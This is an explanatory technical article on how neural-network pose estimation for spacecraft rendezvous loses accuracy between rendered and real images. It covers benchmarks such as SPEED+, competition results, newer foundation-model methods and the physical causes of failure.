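# The sim-to-real gap in testing learned perception for autonomous space operations

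## What does learned perception do on a spacecraft, and how is it tested?

Learned perception is the use of neural networks to interpret what a spacecraft's cameras and other sensors record. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from training on many examples instead of from rules an engineer wrote. During a rendezvous, when one spacecraft approaches another, the network estimates the target's pose from a camera image. The pose is the target's position and orientation relative to the camera, expressed as six numbers. The approaching spacecraft needs a new pose every few seconds to keep clear of a turning solar panel or bring a robot arm to the right spot.

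A space station is easier to approach than a dead satellite because it carries docking markers, sends data by radio and holds its orientation steady. Engineers call an object that provides none of these aids a non-cooperative target. Park and D'Amico (2024), in *Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision*, list RemoveDEBRIS (Surrey Space Centre), ADRAS-J (Astroscale) and ClearSpace-1 (ClearSpace) among the missions that involve such targets. The team behind a servicing mission often still has drawings of the target satellite, and the most accurate methods depend on them.

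### One camera, and almost no pictures to train on

A spacecraft could measure the distance to its target directly with LiDAR, which times the return of laser pulses, but LiDAR adds weight and needs power. The unit that guided the docking of MEV-1, a vehicle that extends the life of ageing satellites, has a specified mass of 12.4 to 15.3 kg and draws about 71 W, according to *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (Church and Nikolian, 2026). *Satellite Pose Estimation Challenge* (Kisantal, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) points out that two cameras side by side can also measure distance, but only if they sit far enough apart, and a small satellite has no room for that. The remaining option is a single camera, which is light and cheap enough for a mission to carry a spare.

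Computing uses up some of this saving. Church and Nikolian ran their largest network on a small graphics computer from a family that has flown in orbit. The board drew 32.0 W and took 133.8 milliseconds per pass, or 10.8 W and 419.8 milliseconds in a low-power setting. Smaller networks need much less computing, and the ones that Park and D'Amico designed for flight take no more than 40 milliseconds on an older, weaker board.

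Training data is the harder problem. The network needs tens of thousands of images of the target, each labelled with the true pose. Nobody can collect them in advance, because the spacecraft gets its first close view of the target when it arrives. Even a photograph from orbit has no label, since a non-cooperative target does not report its orientation. In *SPEED+*, Park, Märtens and colleagues (2021) gave this shortage as the main reason no convolutional network, then the usual type for images, had yet flown for this purpose.

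Developers therefore train on rendered images, which graphics software generates from a 3D model of the target in an exactly known pose. The most studied target is Tango, a small satellite from the Swedish-led PRISMA mission. The public SPEED+ collection holds 59,960 rendered images of it. By comparison, Park and D'Amico had 25 labelled flight images, which are taken by a camera in space.

Rendered images are cleaner than real images from orbit, which are noisy and have black shadows and overexposed metal. The camera and the target also age in ways that are hard to model beforehand. The sim-to-real gap, or domain gap, is the loss of performance when a model developed on rendered images is used on real ones. It concerns learned perception in landing, surface and Earth-observation missions as well as in rendezvous. Researchers have measured it best in rendezvous, because many groups have tested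 their networks on the same images of the same target, with known poses to check against.

### From an image to a pose

When the target is kilometres away, it appears as a dot, and the spacecraft can only track its direction. Pose estimation starts once the target is close enough for its shape to be visible. The camera that Park and colleagues used has a focal length of 17.5 mm and pixels 5.86 micrometres wide, so the focal length equals about 2,989 pixels. An object 1 m long at a distance of 10 m therefore spans about 299 pixels of an image 1,920 pixels wide.

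Many networks accept only small images, often 224 by 224 pixels. Shrinking the whole picture to that width would leave the object 35 pixels long, and only 9 at 40 m. So the software first finds the target and cuts out a square around it, usually with a margin. With a 20 per cent margin, the object fills about 187 of the 224 pixels at any distance. The software places the square using either a separate detection network or the spacecraft's existing estimate of where the target is. Kisantal and colleagues analysed a 2019 competition run by Stanford University and the European Space Agency (ESA). Among eight teams whose networks output the pose directly, those that located the target first had a mean orientation error of 29.66 degrees, compared with 48.03 degrees for the others. Position errors hardly differed.

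A second network then locates keypoints, which are chosen points on the target such as a corner or an antenna tip. Tango usually has eleven. For each keypoint, the network produces a heatmap, a coarse image whose brightest pixel marks the most likely location. The spread of the bright patch can be used to measure uncertainty. The choice of keypoints is partly up to the designer. For the Cygnus cargo craft, *Real-Time, Flight-Ready, Non-Cooperative Spacecraft Pose Estimation Using Monocular Imagery* (2021) used twenty, spread roughly evenly over the surface of the 3D model. A full 3D model of the target isn't necessary. The organisers of the 2019 competition released no model of Tango, and seven teams reconstructed 8 to 11 keypoints from 10 to 20 labelled images.

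From here on the method is geometry. The Perspective-n-Point problem, PnP for short, is to find the pose whose projected 3D points match the image points. Leaving lens distortion aside, a point at (X, Y, Z) relative to the camera, with Z the distance along the viewing direction, appears in the image at

u = f·X/Z + u₀  and  v = f·Y/Z + v₀

where f is the focal length in pixels and (u₀, v₀) is the point where the viewing direction meets the image. The 3D model gives the place P of each keypoint on the target. A rotation R and a shift t, which together are the unknown pose, carry it to R·P + t in front of the camera. Each keypoint thus contributes two equations for six unknowns. Three points are the bare minimum and can still leave several candidate poses; eleven give the solver a surplus with which to smooth out small errors.

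The same equations show that a single camera measures distance less precisely than sideways position. At 10 m, a one-pixel error in the object's position in the image shifts its estimated position sideways by 3.3 mm. A one-pixel error in its apparent length of 299 pixels changes the estimated distance by 3.3 cm, ten times as much. The method requires the target's true size because it estimates distance entirely by comparing apparent size with true size.

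PnP solvers tolerate small errors but not large ones. A common safeguard is RANSAC, which solves the problem repeatedly from small random subsets of the keypoints and keeps the solution that fits the most keypoints. Some bad solutions still get through. Church and Nikolian tested several configurations on thousands of images with true distances of up to about 10 m. In several of them, a single physically impossible solution, wrong by 500 m or more, accounted for most of the average position error.

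The last step in the chain is the navigation filter, which combines successive measurements with a model of the motion to estimate the current state. It can take either the pose from PnP (loose coupling) or the keypoints themselves with their uncertainties (tight coupling). *Evaluation of tightly- and loosely-coupled approaches in CNN-based pose estimation systems* (2021) compared the two on rendered images of Envisat, a defunct European satellite. The filter also sets the deadline for processing each image. Park and D'Amico use CPOD, a 2022 small-satellite mission, as their reference. Its navigation software ran once every two seconds, and its image processing often took longer than that.

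Adding a filter may make the 3D model unnecessary. *Monocular Navigation Relative to Unknown Spacecraft Using a Transformer-Aided Kalman Filter* (2026) describes a network and filter that estimate the pose of a spacecraft that was not in the training data. They start from a rough estimate of its relative orbit and need no prior knowledge of its shape or size. The evidence so far comes from rendered images of spacecraft approaches.

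### Networks that output the pose directly

A simpler design skips the keypoints and trains one network to estimate pose directly from the image. Some of these networks output seven numbers, three for position and four for orientation; others choose among thousands of predefined orientations and blend the nearest ones. They don't need a 3D model or the camera's parameters because they learn both in training. But changing the camera means retraining the whole network, whereas the keypoint pipeline can account for the change in the PnP step (Pauly, Rharbaoui and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey on Deep Learning-Based Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation*).

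The literature repeatedly cites the accuracy figures from the 2019 competition, where the mean orientation error was 1.31 degrees for methods with PnP and 9.76 for direct ones. This comparison deserves less weight than it gets. The published results table reproduces both averages exactly from three PnP entries and seven direct ones, leaving out a fourth PnP entry that placed tenth with a mean error of 35.92 degrees. Including it raises the PnP average to about 10 degrees, which eliminates the difference. The best entries did use PnP, but PnP did not make up for a poor keypoint network.

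Later results are stronger evidence for the keypoint pipeline. Pauly and colleagues note that both winners of the second competition, in 2021–22, used it. On the same two sets of laboratory photographs, Church and Nikolian reach mean errors of 1.17 and 1.56 degrees with keypoints, while the recent direct networks they cite remain above 11 degrees. The trials are not matched, partly because Church and Nikolian used the true pose to crop the images around the target, as Park and D'Amico had. Their errors are therefore those of the pipeline with a perfect detector.

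### How the benchmark scores an error

A pose has two parts in different units, and a ranking needs one number. The main benchmark adds the rotation error in radians to the position error divided by the range:

pose error = 2·arccos |⟨q̂, q⟩| + ‖t̂ − t‖ / ‖t‖

Here t is the true position and t̂ is the estimate. The true and estimated orientations, q and q̂, are quaternions, sets of four numbers that encode a rotation. The first term is the angle of the single rotation that would align the estimated orientation with the true one. It uses the absolute value of the product because a quaternion and its negative represent the same orientation.

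Suppose the estimate is off by 3 degrees in orientation and 0.2 m in position at a range of 10 m. The pose error is the rotation error in radians (0.052) plus the position error divided by the range (0.020), which gives 0.072. At 5 m, the same 0.2 m contributes twice as much and the total rises to 0.092, which is sensible because a position error matters more the closer the spacecraft is. Whether to weight the two terms equally is a judgement. Kisantal and colleagues checked that neither term dominated the other and found that, over their test images, 0.1 m of position error added as much to the pose error as 0.71 degrees of rotation. That equivalence would change with a different mix of distances.

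The true pose for a laboratory photograph is measured, so it has some error of its own. ESA's *Pose Estimation 2021* (2021) therefore counts as zero any rotation error below 0.169 degrees and any position error below 2.173 mm per metre of range, or about 2 cm at 10 m.

The final score is the mean over all test images, which can hide rare large errors. If 99 estimates are off by 1 degree and one has the target facing backwards, an error of 180 degrees, the mean error is only 2.8 degrees. For a spacecraft about to grasp the target, that one image may matter more than the other 99. Some researchers therefore also count flips, which are orientation errors above 30 degrees. On a nearly symmetric body like Tango, a flipped estimate is often the mirror image of the true orientation.

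### Four levels of testing

Engineers can test such a system at four levels, and each makes more of the situation real.

| Level | What is real | What is imitated or missing | Where the true pose comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered images | The target's geometry, if the 3D model is right | Light, surfaces, lens, sensor noise | The software, exactly |
| Testbed images | A camera, a lens, light on a solid object | The target (a mockup), the Sun and the Earth (lamps) | Measurement in the laboratory |
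| Archived flight images | The target, the sunlight, a camera in space | Choice of viewpoint and lighting; any effect of the estimate on the flight | Labelling by hand, or nowhere |
| Operation in orbit | Everything, including the onboard computer and the manoeuvres that follow | Repetition under controlled conditions | Another sensor, if the spacecraft has one |

Kisantal and colleagues produced convincing-looking rendered images by placing real photographs of the Earth behind half of them and adding blur and noise. They showed that the distribution of pixel brightness overlapped with that of a PRISMA flight image. This is a weak check because a brightness distribution doesn't record where the bright pixels are, and a network that looks for corners depends on their positions.

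A testbed image is a photograph of a physical mockup in a laboratory that imitates lighting in orbit. Park and colleagues, who took 9,531 of them for SPEED+, call such images a "weaker surrogate" for images from space. One reason is that the mockup is not made of the same materials as the satellite. The competition also gave entrants an advantage by releasing the unlabelled test photographs in advance. ESA acknowledged that mission developers would normally not have such images before deployment.

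Archived flight images show real spacecraft materials, but there can be too few of them to give a reliable mean error. In a set of 25 images, one estimate that is wrong by 180 degrees adds 7.2 degrees to the mean error. The labels are also often careful guesses made by people.

More realistic labelled images of Tango are scarcer, with about 60,000 in the least realistic set, 9,531 in the next and 25 in the most realistic. Stored images of any origin are also limited because the pose estimated from one doesn't affect the next. In orbit, the spacecraft steers by its estimate, so a wrong pose can change the distance, angle and lighting in the next image and produce views that none of the earlier tests contained.

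## How much accuracy is lost between rendered and real images?

The 2019 competition produced the first measurement of the gap across many teams, although its organisers designed it to compare methods on rendered images. They ranked 48 teams on 2,998 rendered images of Tango, and Kisantal and colleagues also scored the entries on 300 photographs of a full-size mockup. Entrants had 12,000 labelled rendered images and five labelled photographs for training. Every team in the top ten had a higher pose error on the photographs, by a factor of 2.7 to 40. The winner, UniAdelaide, had the largest factor, with its error rising from 0.0094 to 0.3752.

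Scores on rendered images also predicted scores on photographs poorly. The third- and fourth-place teams had similar scores on rendered images (0.0571 and 0.0703), but their scores on photographs differed elevenfold (0.1555 and 1.7201). The eighth-place team scored 5.0. Rotation can add at most π (3.14) to the pose error, so this team's position estimates must have been wrong, on average, by at least 1.86 times the distance to the target.

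These figures probably understate the loss. The laboratory was small, so the mockup was never more than 4.7 m from the camera, while the target in the rendered test images was up to 40.5 m away. Distant targets are harder, so the photographs were easier for a reason unrelated to realism. Three entries scored better on the photographs, and Kisantal and colleagues suggest that the narrow range of poses may be the reason.

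### The first results on SPEED+

SPEED+ removes most of this mismatch. Park and colleagues chose the poses for its rendered images to match those in its photographs, so harder viewpoints cannot explain a worse score on the photographs. The photographs include 6,740 "lightbox" images, which show the mockup under soft light that imitates sunlight reflected from the Earth, and 2,791 "sunlamp" images, which show it under a strong lamp that imitates direct sunlight. Both sets cover all orientations evenly, at distances of up to about 10 m. The team assigned 47,966 of the rendered images to training and the other 11,994 to validation.

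They then trained three existing networks only on rendered images. SPN chooses among 5,000 predefined orientations and blends the five best. KRN outputs the image coordinates of eleven keypoints as plain numbers. HigherHRNet, which its developers built to find human joints, draws a heatmap for each of the same keypoints. The table gives the mean rotation errors in degrees.

| Network | Training images | Rendered | Lightbox | Sunlamp |
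|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPN | Rendered | 7.8 | 65.1 | 93.0 |
| KRN | Rendered | 3.7 | 44.5 | 81.0 |
| HigherHRNet | Rendered | 1.5 | 34.7 | 47.8 |
| KRN (control) | Testbed | – | 6.2 | 5.3 |

Guessing orientations at random would give a mean error of about 126 degrees. SPN's 93-degree error on sunlamp images is closer to that than to its result on rendered images. Position estimates also failed. KRN's mean error on sunlamp images was 14.64 m, even though no target was much more than 10 m away.

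Which network lost the most accuracy depends on whether the loss is measured in degrees or as a multiple of the error on rendered images. HigherHRNet had the smallest increase in degrees, which Park and colleagues took as a hint that heatmaps are more robust to the change of images. But its error grew 23-fold on lightbox images, compared with 12-fold for KRN and 8-fold for SPN. The increase in degrees is the more useful measure for a mission, because the spacecraft has to operate with the actual error, and that error was too large for any of the three networks to be usable.

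The last row of the table is a control. Park and colleagues divided each set of photographs into five parts and tested KRN on each part after training it on the other four. KRN's error fell from 44.5 to 6.2 degrees on lightbox images and from 81.0 to 5.3 degrees on sunlamp images, even though it trained on only about 5,400 and 2,200 images, compared with 47,966 in the original test. The photographs therefore contain the information needed to estimate the pose, and their labels are consistent enough to learn from, so the larger errors in the original test came from poor transfer from rendered images to photographs.

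The control is imperfect because the photographs show infrared tracking markers and mounting holes on the mockup that the rendered images lack. A network trained on photographs could use the markers and holes as landmarks, which would make 5 or 6 degrees look easier to reach than it would be on a real satellite.

Bravo Pérez-Villar, García-Martín and Bescós (2022) found a gap of similar size with their own network in *Spacecraft Pose Estimation Based on Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. They trained a heatmap network on rendered images for ten epochs, or passes through the training set. Its mean rotation error was 1.5 degrees on rendered images and just over 50 degrees on each set of photographs. They did not have the true poses of the photographs, so they measured the error against estimates from their own adapted network, which covered about 30 per cent of the photographs. Those were probably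 the easier ones, because the method labelled an image only when its pose solver found a consistent answer.

### From the 2021 competition to 2026

The second competition, which ran from October 2021 to March 2022, focused on the sim-to-real gap. Thirty-six teams took part, according to the organisers' analysis, *Satellite Pose Estimation Competition 2021* (Park, Märtens and colleagues, 2023). The organisers kept the true poses secret, and teams submitted their estimates to a server for scoring.

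ESA awarded the lightbox category to TangoUnchained, whose mean rotation error was 3.19 degrees, and the sunlamp category to lava1302, whose error was 2.73 degrees. Both errors were less than a tenth of HigherHRNet's a few months earlier. TangoUnchained's error was higher on sunlamp, at 4.30 degrees, as was lava1302's on lightbox, at 6.66 degrees. VPU, the team of Bravo Pérez-Villar and colleagues, came second in both categories and had the best (lowest) average score across the two, 0.0812 compared with TangoUnchained's 0.0816.

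The same five teams took the first five places in both categories, all with mean rotation errors below 10 degrees, while the sixth-placed teams had errors of 16 degrees on lightbox and 22 on sunlamp. The leading teams had also trained on the unlabelled photographs, so their results show what a developer can achieve with images that a real mission would normally lack.

EagerNet, which Ulmer and colleagues presented in 2023, trained only on rendered images and still did better than either competition winner, with errors of 1.75 degrees on lightbox and 2.66 degrees on sunlamp. SPNv3, a small network that Park and D'Amico designed for flight, came close to the winners, also without using photographs.

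In 2026 two groups tried much larger networks built on DINOv3, a vision model that Meta had trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images. Bergia and colleagues used a version with 303 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. According to Church and Nikolian's comparison, that network had errors of 3.27 and 4.06 degrees on the two sets when trained only on rendered images, and 2.57 and 3.25 degrees after further training on unlabelled photographs. Church and Nikolian used only rendered training images. Their errors were 1.90 and 2.26 degrees with the same 303-million-parameter model, and 1.17 and 1.56 degrees with their best configuration of an 840-million-parameter version. They describe the latter pair as the lowest published errors they know of on the two sets.

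| Network | Year | Photographs used in training | Lightbox (degrees) | Sunlamp (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HigherHRNet | 2021 | No | 34.7 | 47.8 |
| TangoUnchained | 2022 | Yes | 3.19 | 4.30 |
| lava1302 | 2022 | Yes | 6.66 | 2.73 |
| VPU | 2022 | Yes | 4.58 | 2.82 |
| EagerNet | 2023 | No | 1.75 | 2.66 |
| Bergia and colleagues | 2026 | No | 3.27 | 4.06 |
| Bergia and colleagues, further training | 2026 | Yes | 2.57 | 3.25 |
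| Church and Nikolian, 303 million parameters, one pass | 2026 | No | 1.90 | 2.26 |
| Church and Nikolian, best configuration | 2026 | No | 1.17 | 1.56 |

Church and Nikolian's network had a mean error of 1.17 degrees on photographs, lower than the 1.5 degrees HigherHRNet had on rendered images in 2021. This does not show that the gap has closed, because Church and Nikolian's results cover only the two sets of photographs. The same network may well be more accurate still on rendered images, the kind it trained on.

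### Where the improvement came from

Church and Nikolian kept the usual keypoint pipeline and replaced its encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into features from which a smaller part, the head, draws the heatmaps. They did not retrain the encoder fully. They used LoRA, a method that leaves each large weight matrix W unchanged and adds a correction to it:

W + (α/r)·B·A

Here α is a fixed scaling constant, and training adjusts only the two thin matrices B and A. If W is d × d, then B is d × r and A is r × d, so training adjusts 2dr numbers instead of d². With r set to 16 or 64, the added parameters were between 0.5 and 3 per cent of the encoder's size.

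Several controls tested whether the gain came from the encoder's size, its earlier training or the new training method. The table's flip columns give the share of photographs on which the network flipped the target. Each row reports a single training run, with one pass through the network per image.

| Encoder | Parameters (millions) | What they trained | Lightbox error (degrees) | Lightbox flips | Sunlamp error (degrees) | Sunlamp flips |
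|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT3 | 22 | Everything | 3.60 | 1.5% | 5.19 | 2.1% |
| EUPE-S | 22 | Head and LoRA | 7.99 | 5.9% | 8.93 | 6.4% |
| SigLIP2-L | 316 | Head only | 44.37 | 53.9% | 58.92 | 70.4% |
| SigLIP2-L | 316 | Head and LoRA | 2.47 | 0.7% | 2.74 | 0.5% |
| DINOv3-L | 303 | Head only | 15.47 | 18.1% | 24.49 | 29.2% |
| DINOv3-L | 303 | Head and LoRA | 1.90 | 0.43% | 2.26 | 0.47% |
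| DINOv3-H+ | 840 | Head and LoRA | 1.34 | 0.13% | 1.84 | 0.21% |

Only the large encoders with LoRA gave low errors, and this held for both SigLIP2-L and DINOv3. With its encoder frozen, and so limited to its general visual training, DINOv3-L flipped the target in 18 per cent of lightbox images and 29 per cent of sunlamp images. Its mean errors on the remaining images were only 3.65 and 5.01 degrees, so it could often find the keypoints roughly but confused one side of the satellite with the other. A modern small encoder with LoRA did worse than an older one of the same size that Church and Nikolian trained in full.

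The improvement is unlikely to have come from a detail of the surrounding pipeline, because the 22-million-parameter DeiT3 run used a similar pipeline and performed in the same range as earlier small networks. The controls do not show whether full training of a large encoder would have worked as well as LoRA.

The comparison with Bergia and colleagues points the same way, but the two setups are much less closely matched. Both groups used the DINOv3-L encoder, and Church and Nikolian's error was 42 per cent lower on lightbox and 44 per cent lower on sunlamp. However, they also used LoRA and gave the network crops of 448 by 448 pixels, twice as wide as Bergia and colleagues' crops. Bergia and colleagues' rendered-only results cover only the 40 per cent of the photographs that they held out for testing. How a team uses a pretrained encoder evidently has a large effect on accuracy.

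### What remains behind a low average

Church and Nikolian's best configuration runs three separately trained copies of the 840-million-parameter network. Each copy processes the image in four orientations, a quarter turn apart, and the software rotates the heatmaps back and averages them. This configuration flipped the target in 0.10 per cent of lightbox images and 0.21 per cent of sunlamp images. In total it failed on 13 of the 9,531 photographs, many of them nearly black or washed out by glare. The network failed on one photograph in each set in every training run.

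If a spacecraft took one image every two seconds and flips occurred independently at the sunlamp rate, it would encounter a flip about every 16 minutes. Assuming independence is optimistic for planning, because a dark or glaring view is likely to persist from one image to the next. Flips in orbit would probably come in groups, with longer quiet periods between them.

Rare failures can distort the average position error even more than the average rotation error, because position errors have no upper limit. In three configurations of the 303-million-parameter network, the impossible solution of 500 m or more came from a single lightbox image, and Church and Nikolian withheld the position averages for them. All the targets were between 2.5 and 9.6 m away, so an error of 500 m is 52 to 200 times the true distance. Averaged over 6,740 images, that one error adds 0.008 to 0.030 to a mean relative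 error that is otherwise about 0.010.

A simple check on the estimated distance would remove this solution, since no target was near 500 m away. But Church and Nikolian found that such a check caught only one flip in each set, because the estimated distances for the others were plausible. For the best configuration, the median position error was 2.5 cm on lightbox and 3.4 cm on sunlamp. A single extreme value barely changes a median, so these figures describe the usual case well but hardly reflect the failures.

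The record also takes more computing time than a single pass, because the best configuration needs twelve passes per image. Church and Nikolian timed a batch of four passes on their small graphics computer at 501.9 milliseconds in its 32 W mode and 1.63 seconds in its 10 W mode. Three batches would take about 1.5 seconds at 32 W or 4.9 seconds at 10 W, not counting the time to take the picture, crop it and solve for the pose. A navigation system that updates every two seconds could barely use the 32 W mode. With the same training settings, one pass through a single copy gives errors of 1.41 and 1.77 degrees, a modest loss of accuracy for a twelfth of the computation.

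### How far the numbers can be compared

The 2026 results' apparent steady advance over EagerNet and the competition winners may partly reflect different test conditions. EagerNet and the competition teams had to find the satellite themselves, whereas Church and Nikolian used perfect crops. They randomly shifted and enlarged the crops during training so that the network would tolerate an imprecise detector, but they did not test it with one. The images that produce flips are often so dark or bright that a detector could have trouble with them as well.

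Church and Nikolian are also at a disadvantage because they count every error in full, while earlier results may include the competition's allowance for very small errors. The allowance is too small to change the order of the table.

A more serious concern is how Church and Nikolian chose their settings. SPEED+ has no separate set of photographs for development, so they followed earlier researchers in comparing settings on the lightbox and sunlamp test images. Picking the best of many attempts on a test set makes the final score look better than it would on new images. To check for this, they took a single network that viewed each image in four orientations, chose how to run it using only the even-numbered photographs in each set, and scored it on the odd-numbered ones. The errors were 1.22 and 1.52 degrees, almost the same as on the full sets.

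This is good evidence that they did not tune the way they ran the network to individual photographs. However, the check cannot show whether their other choices happen to suit this laboratory, because it did not repeat the choice of encoder, LoRA size or learning rate, and the even and odd photographs show the same mockup under the same lamps.

The photographs also exclude some of the worst conditions. Park and colleagues planned 3,000 sunlamp images and discarded 209. In some of these, the reflections were so strong that a person could not guess the pose, and in others the editing had failed to hide the robot arm that held the mockup. Discarding the images with strong reflections makes sense for a fair competition, but a spacecraft still has to handle such reflections during an approach. All of the progress since 2021 concerns one small satellite, with known keypoints, at close range. Church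 and Nikolian acknowledge that they trained and tested on this single target.

### The same problem with a different sensor

Tests with event cameras can show whether the gap is specific to Tango and ordinary cameras. An event camera records when the brightness at each pixel changes, instead of taking whole pictures at intervals. It works well with fast motion and in scenes with both very dark and very bright areas, so one might expect glare and shadow to affect it less than they affect the photographs in SPEED+.

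The SPADES collection contains 179,400 labelled simulated poses of PROBA-2, a small ESA satellite, and 16,930 samples of a mockup recorded with a real event camera. *Direct Regression and Geometric Recovery for Event-based Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2026) describes two systems that Janga, Kota and Chakravarthi entered in a 2026 competition on these recordings. One system located keypoints and solved for the pose from them, while the other estimated the pose directly. Neither had access to the true poses of the real recordings.

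Their keypoint network had a mean rotation error of 110 degrees on the real recordings when trained only on simulated events. Adapting it with unlabelled real recordings, together with smoothing over time, reduced the error to 67 degrees. The direct system had an error of 52 degrees after training on simulated events with added imitations of the laboratory's noise, reflections and other disturbances.

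Janga and colleagues give no scores on simulated events, so the accuracy lost in moving to real recordings cannot be calculated. Weak networks could account for part of the error, but the difference between simulated and real events still seems to account for a large part. The direct system's pose error was 1.73 without any measures to counter that difference and 1.04 with all of them. Real recordings contain faulty pixels and background activity that the simulated ones mostly lack. In two frames illustrated in the paper, this background activity caused keypoint errors large enough to displace the whole pose.

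In older results, SPADES reported average rotation errors of 81 degrees for a direct network and 79 degrees for a keypoint network, both without adaptation. These averages exclude every image on which the network had low confidence. They cover 73 per cent of the recordings for the direct network and only 17 per cent for the keypoint network, so neither can be compared with an average over all images.

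Adding rotation and position errors into one score also hid a large difference between the two 2026 systems. The direct system had the better total, 1.04 against 1.21, because large rotation errors dominated the sum. But its position error was 13.4 per cent of the distance to the target, compared with 2.9 per cent for the keypoint system. At 10 m, those errors are about 1.3 m and 29 cm.

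## Why do models that pass in simulation fail on real hardware?

In flight, light leaves the target, a camera records it, a network on the spacecraft's computer estimates the pose, and the spacecraft moves in response, which changes the next image. Simulation simplifies every one of these stages. Experiments support some of the suspected causes of failure, while others are inferred from physics or geometry.

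| Stage | Shown by experiment | Proposed or calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Harsh light costs more accuracy than soft light | Wrinkled foil, light bounced between surfaces, an aged target |
| Camera | None separately | Saturation, flare, blur, calibration drift, damaged pixels |
| Network | Learning that helps mainly on rendered images | Which rendering artefacts the network uses |
| Computer | Reduced precision, radiation faults | Delay |
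| Motion | None separately | Repeated bad lighting, feedback from wrong estimates |

### Light on foil and metal

The rendered SPEED+ images come from a rasteriser, a program that shades each visible surface with a formula instead of following rays of light through the scene. Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, points out that the formula is a rough fit chosen for speed. Such formulas suit dull surfaces, whose brightness changes gradually as they turn away from the Sun, but foil and polished metal behave more like mirrors. Tilting a mirror by 5 degrees turns its reflection by 10, so a small wrinkle in a foil blanket, which the satellite's drawings don't show, can send a highlight to a different part of the image or out of view.

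A basic rasteriser also leaves out light that bounces from one part of the satellite to another, which ray tracing can include. *Current state of the multi-agent multi-view experimental and digital twin rendezvous (MMEDR-Autonomous)* (2026) describes a project that chose ray tracing for its more realistic light, despite a much longer rendering time. Even with better lighting, a realistic image needs a detailed 3D model, and *NeRF-based Spacecraft Reconstruction from Monocular Imagery Under Illumination Variability and Pose Uncertainty* (2026) describes the model used to render the Tango images as simplified.

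Foil caused problems for computer vision before the current networks existed. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, engineers at the Naval Research Laboratory found in the early 2000s that computer vision struggled with wrinkled thermal blankets. The account gives no error figures.

The two sets of SPEED+ photographs are close to an experiment on lighting, because they show the same mockup over the same range of poses. KRN's mean rotation error was nearly twice as large under the lamp as under soft light. The type of light therefore matters a great deal, but the comparison does not separate the effects of highlights and shadows. *Toward Visually Realistic Simulation* (2026) examined both for robot arms on the ground and concluded that simulators need physically realistic materials and plausible light. This is only weak evidence for spacecraft, because a robot arm indoors rarely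 faces contrasts as strong as those in orbit.

Earthshine, sunlight reflected from the Earth, is harder to assess. It can brighten surfaces that direct sunlight leaves in shadow. Park and colleagues used either the light boxes or the lamp for each photograph, never both, so researchers cannot use SPEED+ to test how a mixture of the two affects a network.

The target may also differ in shape from its 3D model. Park and colleagues give a tolerance of 1.6 mm for the main features of their half-size mockup, which corresponds to 3.2 mm on the satellite. That is enough to tilt a 1 m edge by about 0.2 degrees. Such errors are far too small to explain the losses of 2021, but they begin to matter for a network that is accurate to about 1 degree. A satellite that has spent years in orbit could also have a bent antenna or a loose blanket. The PnP solver would then match correctly located keypoints to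 the wrong places on the 3D model. Nobody knows the size of this error until a spacecraft has inspected the target.

Some changes of shape are predictable, so developers can include them in training. *Deep Learning for Real Time Satellite Pose Estimation* (Lotti, Modenini and colleagues, 2022) used 15,000 rendered images of a COSMO-SkyMed radar satellite with its solar panels at different angles. The networks' average error was similar to their average error on Tango, which has no moving panels. The worst results included views in which a panel hid much of the radar antenna, scenes close to eclipse and images with extreme glare.

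### What the camera adds

A camera pixel can record only a limited amount of light. Everything above the limit becomes the same white, so the edge between two bright surfaces disappears, along with any keypoint on it. Dolgov found that 2.78 per cent of pixels in the sunlamp images were at the limit, compared with 0.08 per cent in the lightbox images and 0.07 per cent in the rendered ones. These figures cover whole frames, which are mostly dark background, so the share on the satellite must be higher.

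Saturation may explain part of the extra performance loss under the lamp, but not the loss under the lightbox's soft light, where networks still fail even though the images saturate hardly more often than rendered ones.

The evidence on blur and noise is inconclusive. Dolgov trained networks with artificial blur, noise and other disturbances, then repeated the training without the blur and noise. Across three pairs of runs, the error on sunlamp images changed by −10.5, +0.3 and −6.7 degrees. But when Dolgov repeated one of the original runs with the same disturbances on the second computer used for these tests, the error changed by 8 degrees, so an effect of this size could be due to chance.

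Calibration drift means that the camera's focal length or image centre no longer matches what the software assumes, for example after launch vibration. In a keypoint pipeline, if the focal length is 0.1 per cent longer than assumed, the target looks 0.1 per cent larger and the estimate places it 0.1 per cent too close, or 1 cm at 10 m. If the image centre has moved by 3 pixels, the position estimate is off by 1 cm sideways at the same distance. Drift of this size would not cause a flip, but a navigation filter cannot average out the error because it affects every image in nearly the same way.

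Radiation can also leave a camera with permanently bright pixels, which a network might mistake for small highlights. Faulty pixels contributed to the difference between simulated and real recordings in the event-camera tests, but we can't infer from this how much they would affect an ordinary camera.

### What the network learns from rendered images

Differences between rendered and real images matter more because networks don't rely only on the target's shape. They can learn any pattern that reduces error on the training images, even one that doesn't exist in orbit. In a rendered image, the shading formula relates a panel's brightness exactly to its angle to the light, so a network can use brightness to estimate orientation. It can also use a repeated surface texture or the way the renderer draws edges. Relying on patterns that predict the answer in the training data but not in real use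 is called shortcut learning. Testing on new rendered images doesn't reveal the problem, because those images contain the same patterns.

Park and colleagues say that convolutional networks overfit to features specific to rendered images, but they did not identify them. Dolgov's experiments, which give more detail, used a network that other researchers had trained on everyday photographs, with an added head that outputs the pose directly. Dolgov first trained only the head, then gave it more images and more of the network's internal features, and finally trained the last block of the network as well. The table gives mean rotation errors in degrees over three runs.

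| Training | Rendered | Lightbox | Sunlamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head only, 4,000 images, 1,000 features | 94.6 | 112.4 | 116.9 |
| Head only, 28,000 images, 2,048 features | 59.0 | 100.9 | 113.8 |
| Head and last block, 28,000 images | 18.2 | 66.8 | 87.9 |

Giving the head more data and features reduced the error on rendered images by 36 degrees but the error on sunlamp images by only 3. Most of what the head learned helped only on rendered images, as one would expect from shortcut learning. Training the last block reduced the rendered error by another 41 degrees, and 83 per cent of that gain carried over to lightbox images and 63 per cent to sunlamp images. So training on rendered images doesn't have to produce shortcuts. Much depends on which part of the network is trained, as Church and Nikolian also found when they compared training only the head with adapting the encoder.

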